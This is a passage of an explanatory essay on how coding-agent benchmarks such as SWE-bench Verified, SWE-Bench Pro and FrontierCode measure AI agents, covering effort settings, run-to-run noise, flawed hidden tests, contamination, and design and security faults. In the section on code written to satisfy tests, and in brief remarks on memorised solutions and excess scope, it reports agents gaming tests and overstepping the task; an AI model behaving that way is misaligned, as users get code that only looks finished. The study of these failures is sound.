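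In GameASG-Bench, by contrast, tool access made a large difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 18 games with full access and between six and nine with restricted access. The two results are compatible because Mehta's agents could build and run their application even without Playwright, while the restricted agents in GameASG-Bench had no browser to try their games in. Being able to run the program probably matters more than having an extra way to look at it.

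Adding prompts for a polished, modern design improved the visual results. At xHigh effort, the one-paragraph version raised the visual rating from 3 to 5 out of 5, but only one of its six runs was perfect on the first try, compared with all six runs without an added prompt. Three of the other runs had problems with Docker and two with dragging. In one run of Opus 4.7, the agent traced a broken drag function to a decorative blur it had added. Asking for a better look can give the agent more code to get wrong, and higher effort didn't compensate for that.

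These findings come from one application and one evaluator, and Mehta did not randomize the conditions. The runs with the one-paragraph prompt took place several weeks after the main ones, so something else may have changed in between. The comparison of effort levels covers only one model, and newer models have since surpassed it. The evaluator worked on a Windows machine, whereas the agents may have tested their work in a Unix-like environment, which may explain some of the Docker and startup failures. The effect of effort is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the exact percentages may not hold for other projects.

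### When more effort doesn't help

Other results suggest that extra effort stops helping at some point. In GameASG-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 7 games at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum. A difference of one game means little, and the share of core checks passed still rose from 82.7% at high to 86.7% at maximum. The Decoder reported that on Vibe Code Bench, another programming benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.7% at the lowest of five effort settings, 89.8% at the middle one and about 88% at the top two.

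FrontierCode 1.1, which grades whether a change is good enough to merge, provides a clearer counter-example. Claude Opus 5.5 got its best score on the main set of tasks, 54.6, at medium effort, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. A likely reason is that the model does more than the task requires at higher effort. In The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*, FrontierCode developer Cheng-Yuan Lee explains that Opus 5 tends to restructure surrounding code at higher effort, which the benchmark counts as an error. In Lee's example, the model changed a single character at the lowest setting, but at xHigh it also rewrote 34 lines around it. Tests of the program's behaviour would probably have accepted both versions.

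*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes running every model five times at each effort level, averaging the five results and publishing the highest average. This somewhat overstates the models' scores. If a model has five equally good effort levels, their measured scores will still differ by chance, and the highest will be on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, publishing the highest adds about 1.7 points. A model with only one effort level gets no such increase. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against a similar mistake, picking the best run after seeing the results.

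If one setting is better than the others, the bias is smaller, and the published score is a fair guide for people who use that setting. But a developer has to choose a setting before the work starts, and Mehta's failures needed more effort while Lee's example needed less. CursorBench, a benchmark from the maker of the Cursor code editor, avoids the problem by listing most models once per effort level, as Epoch AI notes.

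### The harness and the machine

The harness can matter about as much as the effort setting. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI's models in Codex, the company's own harness, with the same models in Terminus 2, which gives them little more than a command line. GPT-5.4 solved 54.7% of tasks in Codex and 50.5% in Terminus 2. The gap was wider for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 50.7% in Codex and 38.3% in Terminus 2.

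Equal scores can also come from completing different tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 18 games in GameASG-Bench with Claude Code and 18 with Codex, but only ten were the same games. Zhang and colleagues ran each game once per harness, and two runs in the same harness would also have produced somewhat different lists, so the result doesn't establish that each harness suits different tasks.

The ranking of harnesses can also change with the model. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced a small model with a larger one from the same family, the gain was more than twice as large in a harness called pi as in either of the other two. When they tested the resulting programs on flights from a later year, the differences were in the same direction but no longer clear. Cognition runs different models in different harnesses for FrontierCode, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, so a difference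 between two models' scores there may be partly due to their harnesses.

In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, changing only the computing resources available to the agent moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 6 percentage points. The gap between leading models is often smaller.

### How large a difference has to be

With 47 tasks, a score is a rough estimate. If we treat the games in GameASG-Bench as a random sample of similar games, Astra's 26 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 69%. Claude Opus 5, with 24 successes (51%), and GPT-5.6 Sol, with 21 (45%), both fall inside that interval, so Astra's lead is weak evidence that it is the better agent. Mehta's samples are smaller, but the effect of effort is still clear because the intervals for 5 of 18 (about 13% to 51%) and 16 of 18 (about 67% to 97%)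 don't overlap. By the same method, the 6 of 6 at xHigh is compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%.

Larger benchmarks have smaller errors, but not negligible ones. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the ten runs of a single agent differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points from lowest to highest. To find out how many runs a comparison needs, researchers can use a common approximation:

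runs per agent ≈ 16 × σ² / d²

The number of runs needed to compare two agents depends on how much the results vary between runs and how large the true difference is. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. With that much variation, 9 runs of each agent give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. For the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference, each agent needs 36 runs. A 10-point difference may show up in one run of each.

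A developer who tries two agents on a single task can easily be misled about which is better. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each combination of agent and model 52 times, so they could calculate how often a smaller trial would give the wrong ranking. When two agents used the same model and were compared by their average over three runs each, the weaker agent would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. In their other experiment, the larger model was clearly better on average, but the smaller one would have won 28% of comparisons based on one run each.

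Some benchmarks now require or report repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five trials per task for results on its leaderboard, as *DeltaSelect* (2026) notes. FrontierSWE, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, runs all models in the same harness and publishes the mean, best and worst of five trials, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*.

Repeating an evaluation reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs, though. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on 32 evolving web applications, repeated its evaluation of some models three times and found that a gap of 0.001 between two of them was well within the noise. But the repeats all used the same 32 applications, so they can't show how much the scores would change with different ones. More repeats wouldn't reduce that uncertainty for a developer whose project is unlike any of the 32.

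## How do hidden tests judge a feature, and how often are they wrong?

SWE-bench and the benchmarks modelled on it grade an agent's solution with tests that a project's developers wrote to check their own. These tests accept some wrong solutions and reject some right ones. Running the agent again can't correct a grading error that recurs on every run.

### How a merged pull request becomes a task

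Suppose the comment site is an open-source project that already has a CSV export. Two years ago somebody opened an issue asking for it, and a volunteer submitted a pull request with the new code and a few tests, which the maintainer merged. To turn this history into a benchmark task, researchers go through the following steps:

1. They collect merged pull requests that resolve an issue and also change the project's tests.
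2. They restore the repository to its state just before the merge, so the export is gone.
3. They use the text of the issue as the prompt.
4. They split the pull request in two. Its code becomes the reference solution, and its tests become the hidden tests.
5. They run the tests without the reference solution and then with it. Tests that fail the first time and pass the second are fail-to-pass tests, which check the new behaviour. Tests that pass both times are pass-to-pass tests, which check that nothing else broke.
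6. When the agent has finished, they add the hidden tests to its final code and run both groups. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

SWE-bench Verified works this way, as Brand and Denain describe. SWE-Bench Pro's prompts give the agent more information by also listing requirements and the interface that the solution should provide (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*).

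The last two steps can go wrong even when the tests are good. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed. If an agent's export feature breaks the login page, and the login tests are in another file, SWE-bench doesn't detect the failure. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran the projects' complete tests on patches (code changes) from three agents, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025). The program that reads the results from the test log can also make mistakes. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that it had misread test names in 54.2% of Verified's tasks (*UTBoost*, 2025). Correcting it exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as successes.

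### Two kinds of error

Most grading errors come from the tests. Suppose the volunteer's test signs in as a moderator, downloads the file and checks that it contains two comments. An agent that leaves out the permission check will still pass. This is a false positive, a wrong solution that the grader accepts.

Suppose the test also requires the first column to have the heading "author_name", which the issue never mentions. An agent that writes "Author" instead has built a good export, but the export fails the test. This is a false negative, a valid solution that the grader rejects.

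The false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct solutions that they reject. Together they determine the published score:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

If an agent gets half of its features right, and the tests have 10% false negatives and 20% false positives, the score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%. The score is only 5 points too high, but 10 of those 55 points come from wrong solutions, so 18% of the accepted features are wrong. With the same tests, the result depends heavily on how good the agent is:

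| True success rate | Score | Accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 47% |
| 50% | 55% | 18% |
| 80% | 76% | 5% |

Hidden tests overstate how often weak agents succeed and slightly understate how often strong ones do. A passing result is least reliable on difficult features, because when an agent seldom succeeds, wrong solutions make up a larger share of those that pass.

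### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were still flawed. That estimate now looks too low, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed".

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the review found serious flaws in 59.4%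 of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation. One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that it takes account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a solution that doesn't happen to use it fails before any test runs.

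In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour the prompt didn't ask for. One pull request had fixed three problems in a mathematical function, and its tests covered all three, but the prompt described only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI had chosen because a strong model struggled with them. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% left little room to measure further improvement.

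OpenAI's other reason was contamination, which means that a model has seen the tasks or their solutions during training. SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories, and AI companies train on public code. To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the prompt for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's ID.

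Contamination matters more when the tests are narrow. If a test requires a particular function name, a model that has never seen the task will probably choose a different one and fail, while a model that remembers the original code knows which name to use. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. How many points contamination adds to a typical score is unknown, because a model that can recall a task might have solved it anyway.

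OpenAI and Anthropic have since added warnings to their own results but kept reporting the scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points to a note about "evidence of memorization" on SWE-Bench Pro in the GPT-5.5 launch announcement. The Claude Opus 4.7 release has a similar footnote covering SWE-Bench Verified, Pro and a multilingual version.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

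In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks were longer, and contamination seemed rarer because no model could reproduce a complete reference solution from memory. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit that Ganhotra dates to July 2026, as do Aggarwal and Hu.

The audit covered the 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked each task's prompt, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two separate ways.

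In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task in its original repository, where they could run the tests, study how models had failed, and check whether an apparently missing requirement was clear from nearby code. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

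In the other method, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis, and OpenAI had disagreements examined further. This method found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarizes the results of the two methods as about 30% of tasks being broken.

The flaws were mainly of four kinds:

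- **Overly strict tests** enforce details that the prompt doesn't mention. OpenAI's February audit called these narrow tests.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer. These correspond to the earlier wide tests.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

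Low coverage mostly causes false positives, and the other three mostly cause false negatives. The two routes disagreed most about low coverage, which was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark but the agents' label for only 4.1%. The true share may be higher than either figure, because both routes examined only tasks that the filter had flagged. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which leave out wrong solutions that the tests accepted.

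On the other hand, the engineers knew that every task they reviewed was suspected of being broken, which may have made them stricter. "Not broken" wasn't the most common verdict on any of the 286 tasks. The two routes assigned the same kind of flaw in only 74% of cases, so the overall share of broken tasks is more reliable than the breakdown by kind of flaw.

The best model scored 80.3% on these tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. A model can pass a broken task because a low-coverage test makes the task easier, or because the model guesses an unstated detail correctly. Some passes may also not reflect the model's own work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis,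 a company that tests AI models, had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models hadn't solved the tasks themselves.

OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody else can check them or recalculate the scores using only the sound tasks. Ganhotra objects to this and argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. It would list what reviewers removed, which unstated details the tests require and what the developers did about contamination, and it would give a second score for any cleaner subset. Other researchers have partly done this for SWE-Bench Pro. According to Aggarwal and Hu, a team led by Pujun Zheng revised 102 of the public tasks for a new version called SWE-Bench Pro Verified, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

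### How many rejected solutions were right?

False negatives are harder to prove than false positives. One counterexample shows that an accepted solution is wrong, but a rejected solution may have failed because the test is faulty or because the solution is wrong. Until recently, the main way to tell which was to have experts read the tasks, as OpenAI did.

Aggarwal and Hu automated this in November 2026. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's prompt and hidden tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. They flagged a task only if both models predicted that some would fail. On tasks where it was already known whether the tests were too strict, this method found 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

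The method flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. In one flagged task, the issue is a request to stop a Django date field from crashing when somebody enters an enormous year. The test passes only if the field returns exactly "0-0-0". Returning what the user typed, as the field already does with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then checked whether these tests had rejected good work. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests where they required something the prompts had left open, and Aggarwal and Hu regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best submissions to Verified's leaderboard. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests.

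However, weakening any test makes it reject fewer patches. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches also passed. They examined some of those patches on the five tasks that produced most of the new passes, and on four of the five, the patches missed a case that the original test had rightly covered. Some of the 61% are probably wrong for the same reason. Counting the whole 61% as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks out of 500 to each submission, or 7 to 12 percentage points, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper limit.

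Benchmark builders can easily miss false negatives because they look just like model failures. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether agents can revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own graders. Of these, 24 were false negatives and 2 were false positives. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

### How many accepted solutions are wrong?

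To look for false positives, researchers write extra tests and run them on solutions the benchmark has already accepted. The studies differ mainly in how they choose these tests.

In *UTBoost*, a language model wrote new tests for the tasks in Verified, and two of the researchers reviewed any case where an accepted patch and the reference solution gave different results. They found 26 tasks with weak tests, and 15.7% of the accepted patches on those tasks were wrong.

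Wang, Pradel and Liu built PatchDiff, a tool that gives a language model an accepted patch and the reference solution and has it write a test that one passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A difference from the reference solution isn't necessarily an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51, often because the issue was too vague. Counting only the certain errors, they estimated that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong and that this raised scores by about 6 points.

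Both studies tested agents that are now out of date. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive method and a stronger model to write the tests. It first added tests for code around the change that the existing tests never ran. A model then invented plausible but wrong solutions and wrote a new test to reject each one that passed. In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed it without converting other values to text.

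Yao and colleagues, whose new tests the reference solution must also pass, study each accepted solution individually. An AI agent compares it with the prompt and writes tests for requirements that it seems to violate, and a second agent discards any that demand something the prompt doesn't require. This table compares the four studies, with separate rows for three of the benchmarks that Yao and colleagues audited:

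| Study | Benchmark | Accepted solutions checked | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Verified, only the 26 tasks with weak tests | 584 | 15.7% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025 | Verified | 877 | about 11% (estimate) |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026 | Verified | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| Yao and colleagues, October 2026 | Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| Yao and colleagues, October 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
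| Yao and colleagues, October 2026 | DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |

The two 2026 studies give very different figures for Verified, partly because Yao and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, while Yu, Cao and colleagues used leaderboard entries from 2025 and earlier. The added tests also differ. SWE-ABS bases its tests on the reference solution, so they can be too strict. Its developers found and corrected this problem in 53 of the 500 tasks. Leaving those tasks out lowers the share of rejected patches from 19.8% to 15.2%. When Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on three other benchmarks, their own audit confirmed only about half of its rejections. The 19.8% is therefore probably too high for current agents, although 7.6% may be too low, since an audit finds only the violations it tests for.

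The 43.5% for DeepSWE is surprising because its tests were written by hand specifically to avoid weak ones. But they may not be much weaker than the other benchmarks' tests. If we assume that none of the three benchmarks rejected a correct solution and that the audit caught every wrong one, Yao and colleagues' counts imply that 24% of wrong solutions passed the tests on Verified, 24% on SWE-Bench Pro and 27% on DeepSWE. If so, the main difference is that agents produce far more wrong solutions on DeepSWE, where only 26% of all attempts survived the audit, compared with 74% on Verified.

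The assumption about false negatives is certainly wrong for Verified, so its real false-positive rate is higher than 24%. Still, the comparison suggests that people who delegate complex features should expect more undetected errors than the Verified figures imply, even if the tests are just as good.

In one DeepSWE example, careful tests missed an error. Agents had to extend a small programming language so that a program could replace several items of a list at once, including in reverse order. The tests took the new values from a separate list, so they didn't catch that one agent's code failed when a program assigned a list to itself in reverse. The code overwrote items it still needed to read.

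Newer benchmarks have similar gaps. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit that gave deliberately damaged results to the graders of existing benchmarks. The graders accepted a defective result on 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and on 3 of 70 in TB-Science, a science benchmark. These counts cover tasks with a proven flaw in the grader and don't measure how often agents' own solutions wrongly pass.

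### Code written to satisfy the tests

Most false positives look like ordinary oversights. Yu, Cao and colleagues examined 100 of the patches they had rejected and found that 47 contained faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. But sometimes an agent writes code to pass a test instead of doing what the user asked for. Yu, Cao and colleagues think this is linked to training that rewards models for passing tests.

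It is hard to tell how often agents write code only to satisfy the tests, partly because intent is hard to establish from finished code. The 43.5% that the audit by Yao and colleagues reports for DeepSWE includes both such code and oversights, so the share written for the tests can't be higher than that and is probably much lower. The distinction matters little to the operator of the comment site, because an export that only satisfies the tests is as useless as one with an honest mistake.

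### Do flawed tests still rank models correctly?

Even with faulty tests, these benchmarks can still show which model is better, as long as the error rates are the same for all models. By the formula above, 10% false negatives and 20% false positives would shrink a true difference of 10 points to 7 but leave the models in the same order.

Rankings partly hold when the tests are improved. After the corrections in *UTBoost*, 34 of the 45 agents on Verified's leaderboard kept their positions. The stronger tests of SWE-ABS changed the position of all 30 agents it covered, and the leader dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But the original top five were within 2.4 points of one another, so their order already meant little. The rank correlation between the old and new lists, where 1 means an identical order, was still 0.82. It would probably have been higher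 if the list had included weak agents as well as the best 30.

The defence is weaker for models with similar scores, because error rates differ between them. A model that saw the tasks in training has an advantage, and some agents produce more doubtful patches than others. In the study by Wang, Pradel and Liu, one agent led another by 60.2% to 53.0%. Excluding patches that behaved differently from the reference solution cut the lead from 7.2 points to 2.2, although some of those patches may have been correct.

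Strong models also tend to differ on the tasks with the worst tests. Aggarwal and Hu flagged only 5% of the Verified tasks that nearly all of the top 30 submissions solved, but 85% of those that none of them solved. Once models have solved most of the sound tasks, further gains must come largely from the flawed ones. A lead of two or three points near the top of such a leaderboard may therefore mean only that one model is better at guessing or remembering what the tests check for.

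## Why can code that passes every test still be wrongly designed?

Better tests would prevent many of these grading errors, but even flawless tests would leave open how an agent builds a feature. The argument runs as follows:

1. A test suite checks a limited number of inputs, so many different programs pass it.
2. Some of those programs behave differently on inputs that no test covers.
3. Others behave identically on every input but differ in structure.
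4. Both kinds of difference start to matter when somebody changes the code, tries to understand it or attacks it, and today's tests do none of these things.

### Two versions of the comment export

Suppose the comment site already has a function that decides who may read a comment:

```python
def can_read(user, comment):
    if comment.legal_hold:
        return user.is_admin
    return user.is_moderator or not comment.hidden
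```

Only administrators may read comments under legal hold, which are evidence in a court case. Only moderators may read hidden comments, and everyone may read the rest. One agent's export calls this function for each comment:

```python
rows = [c for c in comments if can_read(user, c)]
```

Another agent copies only the part of the rule that deals with hidden comments:

```python
rows = [c for c in comments if user.is_moderator or not c.hidden]
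```

The hidden tests create one hidden and one visible comment, then download the file as a moderator and as an ordinary visitor. Both exports pass. Permission depends on four yes-or-no facts, two about the comment and two about the user, which makes 16 combinations, and the tests cover four of them. A rule can give any answer for the other 12 and still pass, so the tests accept 2¹², or 4,096, rules. Most would be absurd, but the second agent's rule is an easy mistake to make. It lets any visitor download a comment under legal hold unless somebody has also hidden it.

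A test with a comment under legal hold would catch this. If somebody adds one and the agent then copies the missing rule as well, the two exports will produce the same result for all 16 combinations, and no test of the file's contents can distinguish them.

A few months later, the operator adds a rule to `can_read` that stops suspended moderators from reading hidden comments. The first export follows the new rule immediately. The second keeps sending hidden comments to suspended moderators, and its tests still pass because none involves a suspension. A developer who searches the project for every use of `can_read` won't find the second export.

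Copying code is sometimes justified. If the export served a legal archive with its own access rules, separate code would be the better design. The right design depends on whether the two pieces of code should change together, and you can't tell that from their current output.

A test could enforce the first design by replacing `can_read` with a stand-in that refuses everyone, then checking that the export is empty. But that test would also reject a sound export that gets its comments from another shared function. It would be too strict, like the tests OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

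The tests for one Django bug couldn't distinguish a flawed fix from the one reviewers eventually chose. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bug, which produced duplicate results from a database. A developer fixed it by adding a call to `distinct()`, and the patch passed all the tests. Others later removed the patch because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. When an agent running Gemini 3 Pro recently tried the same task from SWE-bench, it also used `distinct()` and passed every test.

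To see how common this is, the researchers collected design rules from code reviews in six projects and had three language models judge whether agents' patches followed them. With models from 2025, only 33% to 50% of each agent's patches met every rule that applied, and well over a third broke at least one. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to following the rules (Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was at most 0.12). The model judges agreed with human experts on only about 81% of a sample, and judging errors tend to weaken the measured association, so the true one may be somewhat stronger.

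### The LOG_WARNING case

The hardest cases to judge are those where the code does exactly what the user asked. Lu and colleagues at Cognition describe one from the first version of FrontierCode. The agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` in jsonschema, a C++ project, and use it for every warning in the code. The function had to add the prefix "warning:" and always print to standard error, the channel that command-line programs use to report problems.

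The function returns an output stream, so the caller can send it several lines in a chain. The maintainer expected long warnings to look like this, with the text shortened here:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "You are opting in ...\n"
              << "The only legit use case ...\n"
              << "non-compliant ...\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "You are opting in ...\n";
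std::cerr << "The only legit use case ...\n";
std::cerr << "non-compliant ...\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the C++ name for standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place. But in the second version, only the first line goes through the new function. The other lines go to the right place only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` are the same stream. If the maintainer later changes the function to write to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each multi-line warning, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

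FrontierCode treats this as a blocking fault, so the whole solution scores zero. The case for blocking is that all warning output was supposed to go through one function, presumably so that a later change would need only one edit, and the model's version defeats that purpose for every long warning. But the request was to use the function wherever a message begins with "warning:", and the later lines don't begin that way. Calling the function again for each line would have repeated the prefix, which may be why the model switched to `std::cerr`. A reviewer could correct the code in a few minutes, and the function may never change. Whether the fault should block a merge depends on how much a maintainer cares about making later changes easy when none is planned.

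### Six kinds of fault

Some design faults in agents' code also change how the program behaves, so a well-chosen test could catch them, but only if somebody thinks to write it.

| Fault | What it might look like in the comment export |
|---|---|
| A bug fixed in one place but not in its sibling | The agent puts quotation marks around comments that contain commas, but not around author names |
| An existing abstraction duplicated | The export has its own copy of `can_read` |
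| Logic in the wrong layer | The page hides the export button from visitors, but the download address itself checks nothing |
| Excess scope | The agent also rewrites the search on the moderation page |
| Poor performance at scale | The export sends a separate database query for each comment |
| A security hole | A comment that starts with "=" runs as a formula when a moderator opens the file in a spreadsheet |

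Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a typical failure of thoroughness. The prompt identifies a bug in one code path, and a careless agent fixes it there but leaves the same bug in a parallel path. The benchmark's maintainers consider it fair to penalize this because the agent can find the second bug by reading the code.

Duplication is easier to count. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks whose reference solutions call little-known internal functions of popular Python libraries. The requests describe the desired behaviour without naming the functions. Even the best of eight combinations of model and harness failed to call 24.3% of those functions. After the first request, 13.8% of the task sequences already contained a rewritten version of an existing function. Some of the missed calls may be harmless, since a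 good solution can differ from the reference.

It is less clear that agents do this more than people. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) tested a related prediction, that as a project grows, reviewers need to point agents to code outside the change more often, and that this increase is steeper than for human contributors. It found weak support, because reviewers' comments on human pull requests showed a similar rise.

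*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of logic in the wrong layer, from a pull request to Pydantic, a Python library that checks data. To leave certain extra fields out of the output, the contributor changed the format of a core schema that other programs depend on. A reviewer pointed out that this would break those programs and suggested adding a new parameter instead. Nothing indicates that an agent wrote that code, but an agent did write the code in a similar case from Yu, Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Django's function for locking a file should handle only the error that means another process has the lock. The agent made it catch every operating-system error, so more serious errors never reach the code that calls the function.

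An agent can break such a rule even when the prompt includes it. He, Wang and colleagues built 303 repair tasks around requirements from real code reviews and stated the requirement in each prompt. Of 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) still broke the stated requirement.

In an example of excess scope from The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 rewrote 34 lines around a one-character fix. Kiro, which sells a coding agent, reports that agents are almost twice as likely as people to add guard clauses and defensive error handling. For example, a guard clause might skip any comment that has no author, which keeps the export running but hides why the author is missing. Kiro promotes its own product as the remedy, so the figure needs independent support.

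Slow code can pass tests when the test data is small. An export that sends one query per comment finishes instantly with two comments but may time out with 200,000. Even the first export above would have this problem if `can_read` queried the database on every call, so reusing a function doesn't ensure a good design. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared thirteen current models and found that more capable models wrote more secure and more maintainable code, but not more efficient code.

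### Code that works but isn't secure

Security holes are the best-measured of these faults because researchers can test for them by attacking the finished program. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features that human programmers had first written with a vulnerability and later fixed. The researchers removed each feature, asked agents to write it again without mentioning security, and ran separate tests for function and security. With SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of the solutions worked, but only 11.8% both worked and were secure.

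Newer models do better, but the problem remains. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks, which range from filling in a function to rebuilding thousands of lines. Claude Fable 5 did best, writing code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of the tasks. Kadam found that leading agents now write working but insecure code for about four in ten SusVibes tasks.

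A much better result comes from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), which ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks.

| Study | Agent's model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, December 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25.1% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, October 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |

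The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap between the last two rows. Wu and colleagues chose difficult vulnerabilities, so 25.1% is not an estimate for ordinary features. The experts who audited failed runs also found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. A new feature for the comment site has no original code to copy. But even in the easier set of 48 tasks, the code for six was insecure in all five sessions.

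The type of vulnerability is more informative for the export than the overall rate. Wu and colleagues pooled the results of six models:

| Type of weakness | Attempts that worked and were secure |
|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% |
| Injection (input that the program runs as a command) | 23.9% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Information exposure | 0.7% |

Agents did best when the defence was a local check that careful programmers write anyway, such as confirming that data fits in the memory set aside for it. They did worst when they had to apply a policy that the request never states, such as which data to withhold. The 0.7% is one success in 144 attempts. Those attempts cover only eight vulnerabilities, but the export's legal-hold rule is also an unstated policy of this kind.

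Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of the software. Such a bug typically doesn't crash the program, so automated tools seldom detect it. A general warning helps only partly. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, but results on information exposure stayed near the bottom for every model they retested. Even with the warning, an agent has to work out which comments are confidential.

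### When the tests make the same mistake

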